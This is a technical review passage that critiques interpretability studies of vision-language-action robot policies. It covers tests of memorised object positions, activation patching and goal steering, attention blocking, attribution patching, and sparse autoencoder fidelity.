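Experiments that move objects without intervening on the activations test more directly whether the models have memorised positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the LIBERO scenes for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In one example, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. When they moved the target object, the robot reached towards the object's old position.

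Of these examples, the one with the moved object is the best evidence of memorised positions. A policy that normally tracks its object might try the usual place when it can't see the object, but it shouldn't go there when the object is visible somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues describe these movements but don't count them, so it is unclear how typical they are.

Grant and colleagues report success rates over 50 rollouts per task. When positions changed, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% across the four suites. On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts after the change, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. These are large drops, but a policy that could only follow fixed paths should fail almost every time once the object is out of the gripper's reach on that path.

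In a test that moved objects progressively farther from their usual places, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 never succeeded beyond about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit. If it is metres, π0.5 sometimes succeeded with objects more than 20 cm from their usual places, which no fixed path could achieve.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of changes. Their layout condition combines extra objects in the scene with a new position or orientation for the target object. When they separated the two, several models coped well with extra objects, but success fell sharply when they moved the target. They conclude that the models have a positional bias and may have learned where objects usually are, without a more general understanding of the task.

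The table compares the success rates for the layout condition with those for two changes that leave the objects where they were.

| Model | Original scene | Changed layout | Changed camera | Changed starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

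Coordinate binding doesn't easily explain the last two columns, where changing the camera view or the starting position did more harm than the new layouts. A policy that moves to a stored position doesn't need the camera to locate the object, and it could reach that position from a slightly different start if it took account of where the hand is. The policies may have learned a direct link between familiar images and familiar movements, which fails whenever the images look different. Or an unusual view may prevent the policy from recognising the task, so that it never selects the right stored path. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record where the hand went.

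Newer results on the same benchmark are higher. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, 2.1 percentage points above π0.5. These scores average over all seven kinds of change, so they don't show how well the models cope with moved objects. Both papers describe new arrangements as a weakness of their own models. π0.5 scores about 85% on this benchmark but 8% to 38% on LIBERO-PRO. These results don't conflict, because the two benchmarks move objects by different amounts and in different ways.

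Poor vision could also cause some of the failures with moved objects. Huang and colleagues penalised changes to π0.5's visual encoder, which made the policy much better at handling a displaced moka pot. If the only problem were a position stored in the action pathway, preserving the encoder should have helped much less.

### Twenty-five failures in a row

Grant and colleagues also found that π0.5's success in ordinary rollouts on one task of the Long suite varied with the seed, the number that sets the random choices in a simulation. The model failed with all 25 seeds in one consecutive range, but succeeded with 23 of 25 in one neighbouring range and 20 of 25 in another. They attribute the failures to coordinate binding.

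Chance can't explain the 25 consecutive failures. If each run failed independently with a probability of 14%, as in the neighbouring seed ranges, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be about 5 in 10²². The runs must have had something in common. They more likely shared a single layout than had neighbouring object positions, because a random number generator normally gives unrelated results for consecutive seeds. In another of the study's experiments, the software started every rollout of a task from one fixed layout. If the same happened here, the researchers tested one difficult layout 25 times.

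X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed on all 25 seeds, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23, so the task was possible. The models learned from the same benchmark's demonstrations, which may contain few examples of this layout. If so, the failures would be consistent with memorised positions, but equally with a policy that detects the object poorly in this layout or can't grasp it from an unfamiliar angle. Recordings of the hand's path could show whether it went to a position that was common in training.

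The study's experiments with altered images are similarly ambiguous. Every model the researchers tested failed completely when they flipped the images horizontally or vertically. When they cropped the images around the target object, success was 60%, compared with 0% to 20% for crops at a fixed place. A crop centred on the object no longer shows where the object is on the table, so the policy may have relied on stored positions, or it may have found the object using the robot's joint positions or a wrist camera.

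*Embodied Interpretability*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, describes a more systematic way to find which parts of an image matter. The method masks regions of the image and measures how much the predicted action changes. Policies that depended more on irrelevant regions did worse in new environments. Masking the target should change the action of a policy that tracks it, but should have less effect on a policy that uses a stored position, provided that policy can still recognise the task.

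### Positions relative to what?

Even if a policy uses stored positions, they could be relative to the robot's base or to other things in the scene. A policy might have learned that the bowl is 60 cm in front of the base, or 20 cm to the left of the stove. In the standard LIBERO scenes, the base, the table and the furniture hardly move, so both rules give the same position.

Moving only the bowl doesn't show whether the model relies on the bowl's position relative to the robot's base or relative to the stove, because it changes both. The position changes in LIBERO-PRO have the same problem. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest shifting the whole simulated world together, but they haven't run the experiment. The robot's base would have to stay in place, since moving it with everything else would leave all the relative positions unchanged.

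A third possibility is that the policy has stored a series of displacements from the arm's starting point. The table shows where the hand should go under each rule in a run without injection.

| What the policy does | Only the target moves 10 cm | The whole scene moves 10 cm | Only the arm's starting point moves 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the target | new position | new position | target |
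| Uses a position relative to the base | old position | old position | target |
| Uses a position relative to the scene | old position | new position | target |
| Repeats stored displacements | old position | old position | misses the target by 10 cm |

Each row has a different pattern, so the three tests together could identify the rule. Researchers would also need to run the whole-scene test twice, once with the external cameras moving with the scene and once with them fixed to the base. Otherwise, an unfamiliar camera view could cause failures that look like evidence of stored positions.

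The place where the gripper first closes would be a better measure than success. Let $o$ be the target's position along one axis and $g$ the position of the first grasp. Over many layouts, researchers could fit the line

$$g = c + \beta\,o$$

The slope $\beta$ is near 1 for a policy that tracks the target and near 0 for one that goes to a fixed position. A value in between would mean the policy responds to the target's position but doesn't move far enough. This is plausible for π0.5, which succeeded in some of the LIBERO-PRO rollouts and failed in most. Neither benchmark reports such a slope.

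Injecting recordings into the last layers wouldn't help with any of these tests, because the hand would repeat the recorded movement whichever rule the policy normally uses.

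## Where the instruction enters and where it selects the task

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. Part of this claim follows from the architecture of π0.5, in which the expert receives the instruction only through the backbone's tokens. If two instructions lead to different tasks in the same scene, the difference must therefore have passed through the backbone.

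The experiments can still show how far the backbone has gone by then in identifying the target. It might pass on the words and the image more or less separately, so that the expert has to find the cream cheese, or it might combine them, so that the image information the expert receives already marks the cream cheese as the target.

### Restoring the backbone under an empty instruction

In one experiment, the researchers recorded the activations of π0.5's backbone during a run with the correct instruction. They then ran the same task with an empty instruction and injected the recorded activations into every backbone layer. The table shows success rates from 50 rollouts per suite.

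| Suite | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Empty instruction, backbone injected | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% | 88% |
| Object | 92% | 22% | 70% | 69% |
| Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% | 62% |

Grant and colleagues attribute the injected activations to the visual pathway and conclude that visual context dominates the generation of actions. But the backbone processes words as well as images, and the recordings come from runs with the correct instruction. The runs without injection also had live camera images, yet they succeeded only 6% of the time on the Goal suite. The images alone were not enough, so the recording must have supplied the missing effect of the instruction. On the Spatial suite, where the layout gives a clue to the task, the recording had less to add, and the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

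A better test of vision would be to inject activations recorded in the same scene under an empty instruction or another task's instruction. If the visual content caused the recovery, these activations should work about as well as the original ones.

In OpenVLA-OFT, the same kind of injection led to about 14% success on every suite. The researchers call this minimal recovery and suggest that models with a single pathway depend more on language. On the Object suite, however, this model completes 96% of rollouts with an empty instruction and no injection, so the injection severely reduced success there. Injecting recorded activations with the correct instruction in place left success at 72% to 88%, so they aren't always this harmful. An empty instruction shortens the input, so the recorded activations may have been injected at the wrong token positions. Until someone rules this out, the 14%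 result is weak evidence about how OpenVLA-OFT uses language.

### Setting a layer's output to zero

Setting a layer's output to zero is another way to find out what the layer contributes. Grant and colleagues did this to one layer at a time and ran the policies.

| Model | What they set to zero | Success |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | full output of any one layer | 0% on all four suites |
| GR00T N1.5 | full output of any one action layer | 0% on Goal, Object and Long |
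| OpenVLA-OFT | full output of one of five layers, with an empty instruction | about 0% |
| SmolVLA | MLP output of one expert layer | 71.0% on Goal, 76.5% on Object, 61.8% on Spatial, 19.2% on Long |

The intervention on SmolVLA was much milder, which may be why the model looks robust when compared with its normal rates of 74.8%, 87.6%, 65.6% and 41.2%. In the earlier example, one number in the residual stream is 10 before a layer, attention adds 2 and the MLP adds 1. Setting the full output to zero replaces 13 with 0, which also erases everything earlier layers added. Setting only the MLP output to zero leaves 12. To measure one layer's contribution, researchers would have to remove both of its additions and keep the 10.

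Total failure in X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether losing vision or language caused it, because erasing the residual stream removes both. For GR00T N1.5's four intermediate layers, the researchers report that 40% to 80% of rollouts still succeeded. They infer that success depends mostly on the action layers. But if they really erased the full output of an intermediate layer, the action layers would have received almost no information about the images or the instruction, and so many successes would be hard to explain. Elsewhere, the paper gives 40% to 80% as the drop in success from disturbing the action layers, so the success rate reported for the intermediate layers may be a mistake.

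### Injecting into one part at a time

Grant and colleagues' main evidence for the division of labour comes from SmolVLA, where the override rate was 78.6% for the expert and 25.6% for the backbone. Injection into the expert made the arm reach for the wrong places, while injection into the backbone mostly made it stall until time ran out.

This result is odd for a part that is supposed to select the goal, because activations from another task should send the robot to that task rather than stop it. The limited hook is again the likely explanation. Replacing early MLP outputs alone couldn't restore a missing goal in SmolVLA, so the injection probably never transferred the source task's goal. The expert's rate may also be higher simply because it is closer to the output.

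In π0.5, the researchers could replace the backbone's full layer outputs. On the Spatial suite, injecting another task's activations into the whole backbone lowered success from 100% to 20.6% over 34 rollouts, even though the robot still had the correct instruction. The researchers don't report whether the robot did the other task instead.

They also suggest attributing a failure to the expert when the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, and to the backbone when it makes no committed movement. But if the backbone selects the goal, selecting the wrong one should also make the robot move confidently to the wrong place.

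Linear probes provide weaker support. Their accuracy in identifying the goal peaks at 76.4% in layer 13 of π0.5's backbone and stays between about 62% and 66% in the expert. The paper reports a gap of 14 percentage points, but this compares the backbone's best layer with the expert's last. Comparing the best layer of each gives a gap of 10 points, and at the first layer accuracy is almost 8 points higher in the expert than in the backbone.

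The researchers used the goal-subspace test to try to separate goal from movement within the expert itself. They applied linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that best separate labelled groups, to layer 17 activations from four Goal tasks. Three directions identified the task with 71.9% accuracy. The researchers then picked the 20 of the 1,024 numbers in each activation that mattered most, and replaced only those with values from another task.

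In four of five task pairs, replacing all 1,024 numbers reduced success from 100% to zero. Replacing only the 20 goal-related numbers left success at 100% in three pairs and 67% in a fourth. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that goal and movement are separable, but not as evidence that the 20 numbers control the choice of goal.

Even the weaker conclusion needs a control, because replacing any 20 of the vector's 1,024 numbers might be harmless. If the numbers are of similar size, 20 of them account for only about 14% of the vector's length (the square root of 20/1,024). The researchers also replaced 15 numbers related to the direction of movement, and the policy's behavior again barely changed. If those 15 numbers had determined the movement, replacing them should have disrupted it.

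### Supplying a goal without an instruction

The goal-steering experiment in the same study is far more convincing because it made a policy succeed at a task that the input text didn't mention. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with the filler string described earlier, which keeps every other token in its usual position. They recorded the backbone's activations in three rollouts with the true instruction and three with the filler, and averaged them.

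During new rollouts with the filler, they edited the activations at one backbone layer. In most models they changed only the instruction's positions, or those and all later ones if tokens could attend only to earlier tokens. Let $h_i$ be the activation at position $i$, and let a bar denote an average over the recorded rollouts. They tried three kinds of edit:

- A patch replaces the activation with its average under the true instruction: $h_i \leftarrow \bar h_i^{\text{true}}$.
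- A per-position gap adds the average difference between the two conditions: $h_i \leftarrow h_i + g_i$, with $g_i = \bar h_i^{\text{true}} - \bar h_i^{\text{filler}}$.
- A single direction adds the same vector everywhere, scaled to the size of each activation: $h_i \leftarrow h_i + \rho\,\lVert h_i\rVert\,d$. Here $d$ is the average of all the gaps, scaled to length 1, and $\rho$ sets the strength.

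The controls were random directions of the same size and the edits for other tasks. The table shows the number of rollouts in which the robot completed the chosen task.

| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
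| Patch | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | – | – | – |
| Per-position gap | – | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Single direction | 113 of 150 | 0 of 150 | – | – | – |
| Random direction | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

SmolVLA attempted five Object tasks, and the other models attempted Goal tasks, which all share one scene. In that scene, each task's edit mostly led to that task and hardly ever to another, so the edit must have selected the task. The policy still had to compute the movement from live camera images. This makes the result much stronger evidence than a replay of the last layers, where the recording already contains the movement.

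The single direction in π0.5 worked on nine of the ten tasks. Edits at layer 2 produced the 113 successes, and edits at layer 5 produced 74. Edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot, so the researchers conclude that the backbone reads the instruction in its early layers.

In SmolVLA, the single direction never worked, although the patch was almost as good as the real instruction. This can happen when the gaps at different positions cancel in the average. For example, if the gaps at two positions are (4, 1) and (−4, 1), their average is (0, 1), which loses the large difference in the first number. If the gaps were (4, 1) and (3, 1), the average would preserve it. SmolVLA apparently stores the goal differently at each position, while π0.5 has a component common to all positions.

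In X-VLA, the edit had to cover the image tokens as well as the instruction tokens. The model's encoder lets image and word tokens exchange information in both directions.

Adding the per-position gap had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT. On the eight tasks that the model never completed with the filler, the gap produced 2 successes in 24 rollouts, while the true instruction produced successes in all 24. The model clearly uses the instruction, so its activations must contain that information. An average difference may be too crude for a network that mixes images, words and action slots in one stack, because the right change to an image token depends on what the camera currently shows. Patching in activations computed from the current image under the true instruction would avoid this problem, but the researchers did not try patching on this model.

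Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they computed each edit from rollouts of the same task in the same scene, so it restored a goal that the policy could already pursue there. They didn't test whether an edit can override a competing instruction. It is also unclear from the experiment whether the edit represents an object or a place. The recorded word tokens had already taken in information from the images, so an edit for "bowl" could also carry the bowl's usual position.

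### One average for a whole task

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, had found a similar effect in π0. For each task, Li ran the model on 20 demonstrations and averaged the activations of the instruction's tokens over all time steps, separately for each layer and token position. Li calls this average a text latent. It stays the same throughout a rollout, so unlike the cross-task injections, it can't replay a movement step by step.

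Li then replaced the instruction with spaces and added the text latent to the activations. The success rates below come from 100 rollouts per suite.

| Input to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Spaces | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Spaces, with the text latent added | 94% | 82% | 81% |

Li also translated the text latents back into their closest vocabulary entries. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish, with an occasional recognisable word such as "black" or "stove". With prompts from the first layer of the latents, π0 still completed 92% of Object, 66% of Goal and 98% of Spatial rollouts. π0 may therefore be using the text more as a label for a task than as a sentence.

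Text latents could also combine parts of two tasks. π0 had learned one task that moves the cream cheese into the bowl and another that moves the bowl onto the cabinet, but it usually failed when the cream cheese had to go on the cabinet. Li gave it the new instruction and added a changing mixture of the latents $\mathcal T^1$ and $\mathcal T^2$ from the two familiar tasks. The published formula simplifies to

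$$h \leftarrow h + (1-2\alpha)(\mathcal T^1 - \mathcal T^2)$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over the length of a typical rollout. At the start, the edit pushes the policy towards the cream cheese task and away from the bowl task. Halfway through it is zero, and at the end it pushes the other way.

On 20 new tasks of this kind, the edit raised π0's success from 9% to 83%. When Li replaced the new instruction with spaces, success was only 25% with the same edit, so the words still contributed. When limited to a single layer, the edit worked best in the first few layers, with over 20% success, and became less effective after layer 6. Similarly, edits to π0.5 work at layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 and 13.

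Much of the gain doesn't require access to the activations. Li also gave π0 the instruction for the first familiar task and switched to the instruction for the second midway, which succeeded in 69% of rollouts, so π0 must keep using its instruction after it starts moving. The same switch worked in only 35% of rollouts for π0-FAST, 2% for UniVLA (another VLA) and none for OpenVLA-OFT. These models may have stopped using the instruction by the time of the switch, or they may have been unable to continue from an unfamiliar position.

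### A name that stands for a place

In one of Li's tests of what the instruction selects, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been during training, and the wine bottle stood elsewhere within reach. Li gave π0 the text latents and word vectors for moving the wine bottle, but the robot picked up the orange juice.

The most informative tests changed the instructions and left the activations unedited. The target is at the centre of the scene in five of the ten Object tasks and at the top right in the other five. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for all the central targets and "pick up the alphabet soup" for all the top-right ones, although the cream cheese and the soup were often somewhere else in the scene. Success was 94% for π0, 86% for π0-FAST, 90% for UniVLA and 99% for OpenVLA-OFT.

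This is no surprise for OpenVLA-OFT, which does almost as well on this suite with no instruction. But π0 succeeded only 28% of the time when the instruction contained only spaces. It needed the words, yet it responded to "cream cheese" by picking up whatever was at the centre. When Li moved the targets, all four models failed every time. The gripper went to the target's old position and picked up the object there.

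This is better evidence for memorised positions than the injection experiments, because nobody was replaying a recorded movement. Li didn't publish grasp positions, so the size and consistency of the error are unknown. The result also depends on how a model has been fine-tuned. Huang and colleagues' π0.5 policies followed new object names in most trials when fine-tuning limited changes to the visual encoder.

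### How the words reach the action expert

Successful edits show that the backbone's early word tokens can select a task, but not how this information reaches the expert. It could come directly from the word tokens, or through image tokens that the words have changed. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested these routes by blocking attention between groups of tokens.

Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, then converts each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers added a very large negative number to the scores they wanted to block, which reduces the corresponding weights to zero. Suppose an action token's weights are 0.5 for the images, 0.3 for the words and 0.2 for other action tokens. Blocking the words raises the image weight to about 0.71 and the action weight to about 0.29.

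The table shows π0.5's success rates over 200 rollouts per suite, with the block applied in all layers.

| Blocked connection | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Actions reading text | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Images and words reading each other in the backbone | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0% |
| Both of the above | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
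| Actions reading images | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the Goal suite, the expert did just as well without access to the text. But when the images and words couldn't exchange information in the backbone, success fell to about the level of a policy that always carries out the same task. The instruction therefore seems to affect the movement mainly through the image tokens, which take in the goal from the words. This would also explain why late edits at the word positions failed in π0.5, since most of the goal information would already have passed to the image tokens.

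Shi and colleagues conclude that the strong route from images to actions limits the role of language in π0.5, but their Goal results suggest otherwise, because the image tokens that the expert receives already carry the effect of the instruction. The results also suggest that the backbone combines the instruction and the image before the expert uses them, because the expert failed on most Goal tasks when it had access to both but had to combine them by itself.

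Results on the Long suite show that failure doesn't always mean the expert lacked the instruction. Blocking the exchange between images and words reduced success to zero, but also hiding the text from the expert brought it back to 71.5%. Lack of the instruction can't have caused the complete failure, because the second condition gave the expert even less of it. Word tokens processed without the images are unlike anything in training and may have disrupted the expert's output. Formatting also affected performance. Hiding only a start marker and a line break from the expert lowered success on this suite by 36 percentage points, while hiding the instruction's own words lowered it by 7.5.

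OpenVLA combines the two inputs differently. Its image tokens come first, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the text can't change the image tokens, but the text tokens can take in information from them. When Shi and colleagues stopped the action tokens from attending directly to the images, success ranged from 1% on Long to 44% on Spatial, so some visual information evidently arrived through the text. Blocking the text reduced success to zero on every suite, but that block also covered the fixed question that surrounds every instruction, so it doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

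### Which layers of the expert respond to the wording

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the instruction's influence inside the action-generating part of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions of the Long suite in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym;
- replacing it with a broader term, such as "container" for "basket";
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right";
- naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, such as a trombone;
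- removing the instruction.

For each altered instruction, they put the activation from the original one back into a single layer and measured the change in the flow-matching loss. Exact activation patching needs a separate pass through the network for every layer. To save computation, they first used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

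$$\text{effect} \approx (a^{\text{original}} - a^{\text{altered}})^\top\,\nabla_{a^{\text{altered}}} M$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $M$ is the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss for very small changes to the activation, and the formula assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the original value.

This assumption can give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the activation is a single number $a$ and the loss is $a^2$. The altered instruction gives $a = 1$ and the original gives $a = -2$. Restoring the original activation changes the loss by 4 − 1 = 3, but the slope at $a = 1$ is 2, so the estimated change is (−3) · 2 = −6.

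Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimates against exact patching on a selection of layers. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact results, so they are a good guide. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is not distinguishable from zero. This makes several of the paper's claims about π0.5 doubtful because they rest on the estimates, including the claims that verbs matter more than nouns and that reversed directions have the largest effect.

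The results for GR00T N1.7 are more reliable. Reversed directions had the strongest influence, especially at layers 3, 5 and 7, and most of the effect of language came in the first third of the 32 layers. Naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym, as expected if the policy doesn't rely on the noun to find its target. However, the images may have made the noun redundant, because most Long scenes differ from one another. Without an instruction, π0.5 fails almost completely on the Goal suite but still completes 56.6% of the Long rollouts.

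The sign of the effects is also hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activation lowered the loss, as expected if the correct instruction helps. But when the researchers discuss the last layers, they take negative values to mean that the altered instruction brought the prediction closer to the demonstration.

Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge a more basic limitation of the loss, which is that it compares every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left plate" to "right plate" and the policy correctly moves right, the loss goes up, just as it would if the new word had merely confused the policy. A rollout would distinguish the two cases, because the gripper would end up at the right-hand plate only in the first.

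## Running a robot through sparse autoencoder reconstructions

The edits described so far overwrite whole activations or shift them along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could allow finer control because it splits each activation into a few features from a large learned set, which researchers can study or change one at a time. But features can only explain a policy if they retain the information the policy acts on. Grant and colleagues tested whether they do by rebuilding activations from their features and running the robot on the rebuilt versions.

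### Why a single number is hard to interpret

π0.5's action expert represents each token with 1,024 numbers. The network may need to represent more quantities than that, and nothing in its training reserves one number for each quantity. It can instead store a quantity as a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers. Directions can overlap without much confusion as long as only a few of the quantities are present at any moment. Each number then contributes to many quantities.

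Suppose an activation has only two numbers but the network represents three quantities: reaching as the direction (1, 0), lifting as (0, 1) and closing the gripper as (0.6, 0.8). If the first number is 3, the robot could be reaching with strength 3 or closing its gripper with strength 5. If the whole activation is (3, 4), reaching alone can't explain it, but closing the gripper with strength 5 could, and so could reaching with strength 3 while lifting with strength 4. An SAE favours the explanation that uses fewer features, which here is closing the gripper.

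The labels in this example are invented. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann and colleagues, 2026) reports features with recognisable meanings, but a reconstruction can contain such features and still be too inaccurate to control a robot.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Grant and colleagues use TopK SAEs, a design that Gao and colleagues developed for language models. An encoder calculates a strength for every feature and keeps only the $k$ largest:

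$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a learned offset, and $z$ lists the strengths, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

In the example, let $k = 1$ and $b = 0$, and let the encoder take the dot product of the activation with each of the three directions. For (3, 4) the strengths are 3, 4 and 5. The encoder keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. For (3.2, 0.4) the strengths are 3.2, 0.4 and 2.24. The encoder keeps the 3.2, and the decoder returns (3.2, 0), losing the 0.4.

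Training adjusts both matrices to make such losses small. One problem is that a feature that never ranks among the $k$ strongest has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives training no way to improve it. The loss therefore has an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2, \qquad e = h-\hat h$$

The vector $e$ is the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, and $\hat e$ is an attempt to rebuild $e$ using only features that have been inactive for a long time. This gives unused features a training signal, but some stay inactive. In the first action layer of GR00T N1.5, only 3,654 of 12,288 features were ever active, compared with 9,317 in the last.

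Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on five models. They set $k$ to 64 and gave each SAE four or eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions. With eight times as many, an SAE for π0.5's expert has 8,192 features, of which fewer than 1% are active for any one token.

The score for a reconstruction is its normalised error, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Subtracting this from 1 gives $R^2$, so an error of 0.05 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.95.

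### Putting the reconstruction to work

In the fidelity test, the researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them at every pass through the network. The later layers compute as usual, and the robot carries out the resulting actions. If the SAE has lost nothing important, the success rate should stay the same.

They compared two ways of applying an SAE to the action tokens. A per-token SAE encodes and rebuilds each token's vector separately. A mean-pooled SAE averages all the tokens' vectors, rebuilds the average and copies the result to every position. The table shows average success over all tested layers.

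| Model and part | Unmodified | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, language model | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA, transformer | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Success varied a lot between layers, which the averages don't show. On the Object suite, success with per-token SAEs in π0.5's expert ranged from 55% to 100% depending on the layer. In OpenVLA-OFT, success declined after layer 20 on all four suites. Per-token SAEs also reduced π0.5's success more on longer tasks, by 15.7 percentage points on Long compared with 2.8 on Spatial.

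Grant and colleagues argue that each action token in π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carries distinct information about its phase of the movement. They argue that the tokens in the other three models are nearly identical, so averaging them does little harm.

The explanation fits how π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT produce actions. π0.5's 50 action tokens correspond to 50 successive actions, so averaging across them can mix an approach with a grasp. OpenVLA-OFT has 56 action slots, one for each of the seven numbers in eight actions, so averaging also mixes changes in position with the gripper command.

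SmolVLA's result is much weaker evidence about its tokens, because its SAEs reconstruct only the MLP output and leave the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Even setting this output to zero left average success at about 57% across the four suites, so a poor reconstruction could do only limited damage.

The explanation doesn't fully fit X-VLA either. If its action tokens were nearly identical, the two kinds of SAE would have almost the same vectors to rebuild, and the per-token version should do about as well as the mean-pooled one, but it did 30 percentage points worse. An earlier manuscript listed much closer results for X-VLA, with 92% to 98% of normal performance for per-token SAEs and 94% to 100% for mean-pooled ones.

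### What averaging destroys

Grant and colleagues describe π0.5's collapse under mean pooling as a failure despite high reconstruction quality, with an $R^2$ above 0.95 for these SAEs. A high score is compatible with this failure because, as the researchers describe it, a mean-pooled SAE learns to reconstruct the average over positions. Its training score therefore measures how well it reproduces that average, not the individual tokens that the robot's network needs.

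Suppose two action tokens have the vectors (4, 0) and (−4, 2), and the first number encodes vertical movement, so the robot should move up and then down. The average is (0, 1), which a perfect mean-pooled SAE reconstructs exactly. But (0, 1) then replaces both tokens' vectors, so neither token encodes any vertical movement.

For $n$ tokens $h_i$ with the average $\bar h$, the total error from copying one vector $\hat h$ to every position is

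$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i-\hat h\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2 + n\,\lVert \bar h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

Training a mean-pooled SAE reduces only the last term. The other term measures how much the tokens differ from each other, and no SAE can reduce it after the tokens are averaged. In the example, the last term is 0 and the other is 34, which equals the tokens' total squared distance from their average. $R^2$ against the two individual tokens is therefore 0, even though the SAE reconstructs the pooled vector perfectly.

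The researchers could test the proposed division into two groups by directly measuring how much the action tokens differ within each model, or by running a rollout in which they average the tokens without using an SAE. They report neither test for the action tokens.

π0.5's backbone shows a different pattern. On the Object suite, mean-pooled SAEs in backbone layers 0 to 12 reduced success to zero, but in layers 14 to 17 the robot still completed 60% to 85% of its tasks. Grant and colleagues infer that the backbone's late activations hardly vary by position. However, the expert takes information from the backbone at every layer. If the researchers alter the backbone at layer 14, the expert can still use the intact information from the layers before it. The output of the last backbone layer shouldn't reach the expert at all, so the robot's success there is no evidence about that layer's tokens.

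### Small errors in the wrong place

Scoring against individual tokens removes the problem with averaging, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed. $R^2$ weights each direction by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters for the movement. Suppose one number in the activation is 10 or −10 depending on the scene, and another is 1 or −1 depending on whether the gripper should close. A reconstruction that keeps the scene number and sets the gripper number to zero has an $R^2$ of 1 − 1/101, or 0.99, yet the robot could no longer grasp anything.

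Across the five models, reconstruction error is only loosely related to the robot's success. Per-token SAEs for X-VLA have an average reconstruction error of only 0.008, but the robot kept just over half of its normal success rate. For OpenVLA-OFT, the error is nine times as large, yet the robot kept 84% of it.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports the same problem for OpenVLA and π0.5. All of its per-layer SAEs explained at least 91% of the variance, and most at least 96%, but neither this score nor the share of features in use predicted success in rollouts. The researchers therefore judge their SAEs by running the robot on the reconstructed activations. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) found that more accurate reconstruction does not always give better control in action tokenizers either, which compress movements into tokens. A method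 based on cosine waves had a success rate three percentage points higher than principal component analysis, despite reconstructing the movements less accurately. A learned autoencoder had the smallest error but not the highest success rate.

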